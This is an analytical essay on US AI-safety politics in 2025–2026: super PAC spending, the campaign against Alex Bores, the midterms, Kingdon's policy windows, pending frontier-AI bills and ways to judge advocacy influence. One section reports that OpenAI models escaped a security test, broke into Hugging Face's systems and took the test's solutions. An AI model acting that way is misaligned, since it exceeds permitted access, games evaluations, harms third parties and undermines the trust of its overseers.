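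The best evidence that protests can change votes comes from the Tea Party, the conservative movement that held rallies across America on 15 April 2009. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the comparison is close to an experiment. In the dry places, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But the rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, and their supporters could join one of the two main parties.

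Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party, now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to win over conservatives. His wife, Randan, leads its work with religious groups. They told Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI catastrophe, that the Alliance lobbies, organises volunteers and builds coalitions of Republicans, parents and faith leaders. Randan argues that people who believe God created humans in his own image have a moral obligation to defend humanity. Listeners can accept this argument without knowing anything about neural networks, and they hear it from someone who shares their values, which Lupia considers essential to persuasion.

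The Steinhausers cite Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as Republicans who already favour AI safeguards. Their support is evidence that a conservative case for regulation exists, but not that the Alliance created it, since Hawley in particular had attacked technology companies for years. The Alliance says its biggest problem is that more people offer to help than it can organise. That suggests interest among conservatives, though no one has measured whether the Alliance's work changes how churchgoers or senators vote.

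Shapira doubted that small bills and protests against data centres would lead to action quickly enough. The Steinhausers replied that these efforts build the coalition needed to regulate superintelligence. Their argument depends on whether people who join to stop a local data centre stay in the coalition after the project moves elsewhere.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 and was modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. The plan was to raise a large sum and punish a few opponents to deter other politicians from opposing it, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Intercept. Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.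 One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

Public First is its main rival. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Axios reported that $20 million of Public First's $80 million came from Anthropic, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at half, or $40 million. Both give the same total, so a later gift alone can't explain the difference. Axios may have counted only the first of several gifts.

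| Spender | Aim | Spending on the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Over $63 million |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million |
| Tomorrow Together | Limits on AI and data centres, through Democrats | $6.5 million |
| Fairshake | Crypto industry's interests | $166 million |
| Elon Musk | Mostly Republican candidates | Over $445 million |

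The figure for Tomorrow Together comes from Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, and the rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI companies or their leaders supplied much of the money on both sides, although people often describe this as a contest between the AI industry and its critics. Only Tomorrow Together openly tries to help one party. After the midterms it announced $1.1 million of research into how Democrats should talk to voters about AI.

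According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy. Kalla and Broockman's (2018) *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* supports that choice. They combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that contact and advertising have zero effect on whom people choose in a general election. But they found that campaigns can persuade people in primaries, where voters can't decide by party because all the candidates belong to the same one.

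Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). These rates are weak evidence of which group spent its money better, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway.

Politicians don't always agree with the donors who support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

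### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House, Leading the Future made him its first major target and spent about $8 million against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI law. The group evidently thought Democratic voters would object more to Palantir's immigration work than to the law.

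Public First spent $15 million to support Bores, nearly twice as much. He lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, on 23 June by 35% to 39%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10%.

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", and a margin of four points is small enough for $8 million to have mattered. But Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul both supported him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). The candidates' views on Israel were also a main subject of the race. With Bloomberg's money included, the spending against Bores or for Lasher came to $18 million, slightly more than Public First spent on Bores. (Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem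 Nomination in Crowded Race* puts all super PAC spending on the race at $27 million, less than these sums together, so its count may have left some of the money out.)

The attacks may have helped Bores in one respect, because the outside spending raised his profile as a leading advocate of regulation. A state legislator with an ordinary record does not normally attract national attention.

The result could discourage other politicians from supporting AI bills, since Bores wrote one and lost after the industry attacked him. But they could also draw the opposite lesson, because Leading the Future lost support afterwards. Many OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

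### Did AI move votes in November?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption. According to Wiblin, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

Some Democrats and advocates said that AI as an issue deserved part of the credit for the victory. Bores called alliances with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Politico). The best evidence for their claim is that Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania campaigned against data centres and won. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, agreed that AI and data centres had been a factor and said that the "beat China" message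 had not persuaded voters. Her opinion counts for more than Bores's because she had no reason to flatter the Democrats.

However, Democrats also won in places where AI was not a main issue, so a candidate's win after campaigning against data centres shows little about whether the issue helped. A researcher would have to compare those candidates with similar Democrats in similar districts who said nothing about AI, and nobody had published such a comparison by the end of November. The defeat of Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina is even weaker evidence. AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on her campaign, but Miller and colleagues note that one of them joined in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly at risk. The committees seem to have spent the money because she was already vulnerable, so their spending can hardly explain why she was.

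Voters' own explanations suggest they had reasons other than AI. In a Pew survey before the election, 44% of respondents regarded their vote as a vote against Trump. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on him, and its summary of the exit polls discusses the economy, tariffs, immigration and Iran but does not mention AI.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that one in twenty of the voters who called AI crucial switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of it. They would make up 1.25% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the Democrats' margin would rise by 2.5 points. That could decide a close House race, but not Texas, which Wiblin says Democrats won by 11 points. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, which seems plausible.

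Even this effect would not show that people were voting about catastrophe. About six in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said that AI would hurt society more than help it, but voters who expect to lose their jobs would give the same answer as voters who expect human extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in the network's exit poll opposed building data centres in their own communities, and that over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote.

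Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. NDTV Profit gives a different count, of 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. Rejecting a data centre for those reasons does not express a view on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and a developer could meet some of the objections by paying for a new power line.

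The two worries do overlap. CBS News found that voters' opinions of data centres were related to their opinions of AI, and some candidates connected the two issues. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product risks human extinction. But he used the warning to attack billionaires, and his listeners could applaud the attack without believing the warning.

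### Can a group campaign and still seem neutral?

Legislators may not distinguish between a group that briefs them and one that spends money on elections, even when the two are legally separate. Carson co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which briefs Congress, and also leads Public First, which spends millions on congressional races. A member who meets him to discuss a bill knows that Public First could spend money to help her or her opponent. She will probably listen carefully, as much out of self-interest as trust.

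Experimental evidence suggests that taking sides in an election damages trust in a source, mainly among people on the other side. In 2020 the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment in which a random selection of Americans learned of the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted Nature much less, were less willing to read its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

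The most worrying result for AI safety researchers is the loss of trust in scientists generally, because it affected scientists who had endorsed nobody. An institute that spends nothing on elections could lose Republican readers because a campaign group with similar views helped to defeat Republicans. However, Nature was a respected journal that many people expected to be neutral, and a group that legislators already regard as a lobby has less trust to lose.

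Public First tries to limit the damage from a partisan split over AI by having a leader from each party and supporting candidates from both. Tomorrow Together accepts the split. One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, told Riccardi that voters did not know which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Democrats now had the lead. That is good news for a Democratic organisation. Brendan Steinhauser wants to avoid a split because he has to persuade Republicans. A Republican senator has less reason to adopt a cause that his opponents are using to take his seat.

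## How attention becomes legislation, and where it stops

By December 2026, members of Congress had held hearings on AI, introduced many bills and gone through an election in which AI came up nationwide, but they had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. The best-known explanation of why interest so often fails to produce a law comes from the political scientist John Kingdon.

### Policy windows

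Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon wanted to know why officials suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others for decades. He described three processes that run largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem they should fix. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. Elections, public opinion and pressure groups change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when the three come together, but someone still has to use it. Kingdon called the people who do so policy entrepreneurs.

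A disaster or scandal can open a policy window, but Kingdon thought a single event rarely opens one unless it confirms a worry that officials already have. Elections and budget deadlines open other windows on a known schedule. A window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when a first attempt fails and nobody wants to spend more effort on it, when the event drops out of the news, when key people leave their posts, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

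Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after a bill has passed or failed than before. An observer can always find a problem, a proposal and some political will behind a bill that passed, or say that one of them was missing if it failed. Kingdon also focused mainly on how subjects get onto the agenda. A bill then has to get through committees, both chambers and the president's office, where a different set of people can stop it.

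### The Senate rejects a moratorium

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The House had passed the moratorium as part of that bill.

Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing control over their states' laws. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state rules on social media and chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode also campaigned against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised it in the New York Times.

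Blackburn negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. By the time of the vote the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it. So fewer senators opposed the idea than voted against it.

The vote mattered to groups that fear a catastrophe because it left California and New York free to pass their laws on frontier models. But it is weak evidence that senators shared that fear. Blocking a proposal is also easier than passing one, since a governor who dislikes federal interference and a parent who dislikes chatbots can both oppose a moratorium without agreeing on what an AI law should contain.

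President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 executive order called for a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund.

### The Hugging Face breach and the kill switch bill

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained the test's solutions. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

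Lieu and Moran probably had much of the text already, since two days is very little time to write a bill with cost thresholds, reporting deadlines and a scale of fines. The idea was older. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, and Alex Sobel had proposed emergency shutdown powers at Westminster in March. This fits Kingdon's finding that proposals are usually ready before a problem comes along.

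Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

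The bill might not have applied to the breach that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that, under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a covered system must be one that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Either the sponsors had other accidents in mind, or they wrote this part too quickly. Both would be natural results of hurrying to act while the breach still had attention.

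People also disagreed about what the breach meant. Lieu said it showed that powerful systems can go rogue and even resist human intervention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system had done what it was directed to do and found security flaws along the way. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought it showed that companies should not work on safety in secret. A legislator could cite the same event to support a shutdown law, better cybersecurity or open models.

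Thierer also argued that a federal standard could become a "false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed. He doubted that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to prevent such an intrusion. That doubt is well founded, because the department would first have to consult commerce and intelligence officials. But it weakens the case for requiring companies to keep a working switch of their own much less than the case for letting the government order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill, which Rand Paul blocked in September, included the switch requirement but not the government power.

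### September 2026: nineteen days in the Senate

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, three senators were already working on a bill about catastrophic risk: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill was the only option with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the policy window was "open, for now".

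The senators' draft would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a model's release, and limiting states' power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters got these details from aides and lobbyists for *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), but could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

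By 11 September the senators disagreed over how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window before the midterms "essentially shut". On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that he was frustrated.

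Advocates made the negotiation harder by insisting that states stay free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a broad group of organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups asked for this freedom, binding government standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum. Their demand on states conflicted with the limits on state laws that the technology industry hoped to gain from a federal law. The groups had a sensible reason to insist, since a weak federal law that cancelled strong state ones could leave the country with fewer protections than before. But there is no evidence that their letter caused the impasse, and the senators were already arguing before it appeared.

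### What the main bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have the most detailed proposal for routine oversight. They published a draft in June and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the kill switch bill. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess them.

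The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about risk, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan released an outline that would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

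The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause all work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

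| Proposal | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies must be able to shut down their largest systems, and the government may order it | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspension of a model | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it, with no new text yet |
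| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Developers must show reasonable care, and government auditors may test models | No published bill; talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | In House Oversight and Senate Commerce |

The group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to frontier AI around the start of December. Its leader, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that a pause would give a slow legislature time to write good laws. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and the people who can block a modest audit bill can also block a pause.

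### Who can stop a bill

Committee chairs decide which bills in their field get a hearing and a vote, so they resist losing jurisdiction. AI falls under many committees. A whistleblower bill that Obernolte introduced in 2025 went to the House Education and Workforce Committee and had received no vote there by late November 2026. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to handle AI in one place. Cruz said taking it away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House lobbied against a similar panel. The chairs' objection is partly self-interested, but a new committee would also need months to hire staff, while existing committees already have some staff who know the subject.

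Party leaders control the time available for votes. When Coxon's warning spread in September, the House had four working days left before the election. Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson used the last week for a narrow bill on data centres. Johnson said on television that AI legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democratic leaders have promised to make AI a priority in January. But Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, also led the Senate during the last burst of interest in AI, when he held the private forums of 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg list bipartisan bills that failed while he was majority leader, including limits on deceptive AI in elections. They blame the closed-door process, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

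Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes because of the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority prolong debate. Democrats will have 56 in January, so they will need at least four Republicans, which is achievable on some AI subjects. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up an energy bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Senators of both parties hear from constituents about their electricity bills, but few hear from them about licensed auditors.

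The president may be the largest obstacle. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. His later accord with the heads of six companies is voluntary. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A likely veto also makes congressional leaders reluctant to spend scarce time on a bill.

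Congress can avoid some of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a bill that has to pass. Late in 2026, members of both parties wanted tighter limits on chip exports after a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese agent. Several bills already contained suitable wording, and Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, which set a deadline. This method gets a measure a vote but does not guarantee that it survives. The moratorium's supporters tried it with the budget bill in 2025 and failed.

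There are also reasons to expect progress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that public interest and new state laws had made her more hopeful than a year earlier. Owen Daniels of CSET suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the March framework in which the White House asked Congress to protect children and hold down electricity prices. The president might sign such a bill, but neither goal has much to do with loss of control over AI.

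### How AI becomes a party issue

A bill with sponsors from both parties can lose one party's support if its subject becomes associated with the other. Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied how this happens in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In December 2021, as a follow-up to the email experiment on stories and expert information, they invited 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey about AI. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also examined four debates over AI regulation that became law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

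Both parties broadly supported AI regulation at the time, including some measures the researchers had expected to be controversial. Neither party was yet closely identified with the issue, and legislators deferred to experts they considered nonpartisan. A rule about algorithms might count as insurance, policing or education policy, so advocates could also choose the field in which the parties fought least. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping".

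They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who campaigns for it and which existing field of policy it joins. All four were changing by 2026. Some candidates presented AI as a problem of billionaires and electricity prices. Proposals had moved from task forces to audits, shutdown orders and prison sentences. Rival super PACs had spent tens of millions of dollars. AI was also becoming its own field of policy, which gave advocates fewer chances to place a bill in another field where it would attract little attention.

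The survey is a weak guide to what legislators think now, because it was conducted before ChatGPT was released and the few who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The case studies cover only bills that passed. Failed bills may have had the same respected experts and careful placement, in which case those features would not explain why the others passed. The researchers deliberately chose regulatory laws because regulation normally divides the parties. The agreement they found is therefore more impressive than agreement to create a study group would be.

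The division was still incomplete at the end of 2026. Moran co-sponsored the kill switch bill and co-chairs the new House caucus on AI safety. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it in 2026 but planned to bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a Washington conference, he objected to a proposal to stop states from acting for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

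### Why states passed laws first

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few states have regulated the most powerful models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's SB 53. Before signing, Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and reduced the penalties. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. California then went further in September with a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes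 it as the first of its kind and says OpenAI supported it.

Fewer people in these states could block a bill. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both chambers in each state, and a minority could not hold up a bill as easily as in the US Senate. A governor who disliked part of a bill could bargain over it with members of the same party. The states could also copy from each other. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on.

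Companies complain that they face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, says this is hardest on small businesses, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult. However, the frontier laws exempt nearly all small businesses. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster growth would raise tax revenue, but this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI.

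Outside groups are easiest to trace in California, where bills such as SB 1047 name their sponsors. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported New York's law, but their endorsement does not show who wrote its clauses. In Connecticut, the outside group CCIA testified against a broad AI bill in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it.

### Who can claim credit for a bill

An organisation causes a bill if legislators would not have introduced it, or would have written it differently, without that organisation's work. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and a bill usually has several possible explanations. An accident may have alarmed the sponsor, a company may have asked for rules, or a legislator may have wanted the law for years.

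The dates rule out some of these explanations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June, so neither the July breach nor Coxon's resignation can have caused it. Thune told Reuters in July that the Senate bill would address catastrophic risks, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Coxon's warning may have sped up both bills, but it did not start either. The kill switch bill followed the breach so closely that the breach almost certainly affected its timing, even if the text had been written earlier.

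The AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI all backed the kill switch bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. These groups would probably have supported the bill whoever wrote it, so their support is weak evidence of who shaped it.

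Evidence that a group shaped a bill is stronger when it has a higher likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the group shaped the bill divided by the probability if it did not. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a group shaped a bill, and the group then endorses it. If the chance of an endorsement was 95% with the group's influence and 80% without it, the ratio is about 1.2, and the estimate rises only to 23%. Then a journalist finds that an odd definition from the group's earlier draft appears word for word in the bill. If the chance of this was 30% with the group's influence and 1% without it, the ratio is 30, and the estimate rises to about 90%. The match would be weak evidence if both texts had copied an older law.

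Dated drafts, emails and staff testimony are better evidence still, particularly when the person confirming the influence would prefer to deny it. By this standard, ControlAI's claim to have written Sobel's bill is sound, because it drafted the text he introduced, but it has not shown that it changed the government's policy. RAND's influence on Biden's executive order is partly established, since RAND acknowledged making recommendations. Anyone with the successive drafts could check the Center for AI Policy's claim that congressional offices accepted its edits, because the claim concerns specific wording.

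It is still unclear whether advocacy groups influenced Trahan's rewrite. In September they asked for a federal law that let states do more, and more than 50 groups repeated the demand after the election. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that they also wanted party leaders to deny committee chairmanships to allies of the technology industry. Two weeks later, Trahan's outline included the change on state laws. But she might have made it anyway, because her party had just won the House, she needed fewer Republican votes, and Lieu had said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. An email showing that her staff planned the change before the election, at a group's request, would greatly strengthen the case that the groups influenced her.

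Researchers could measure influence better in future by comparing states where a group supplied model legislation with states where it did nothing. Every legislature learned about the Hugging Face breach at about the same time, so the breach alone cannot explain why one introduced a shutdown bill and a similar one did not. But groups normally work where legislators already seem receptive, which would make them look more effective than they are. A group could avoid this bias by choosing at random where to work among the states it considers equally promising.
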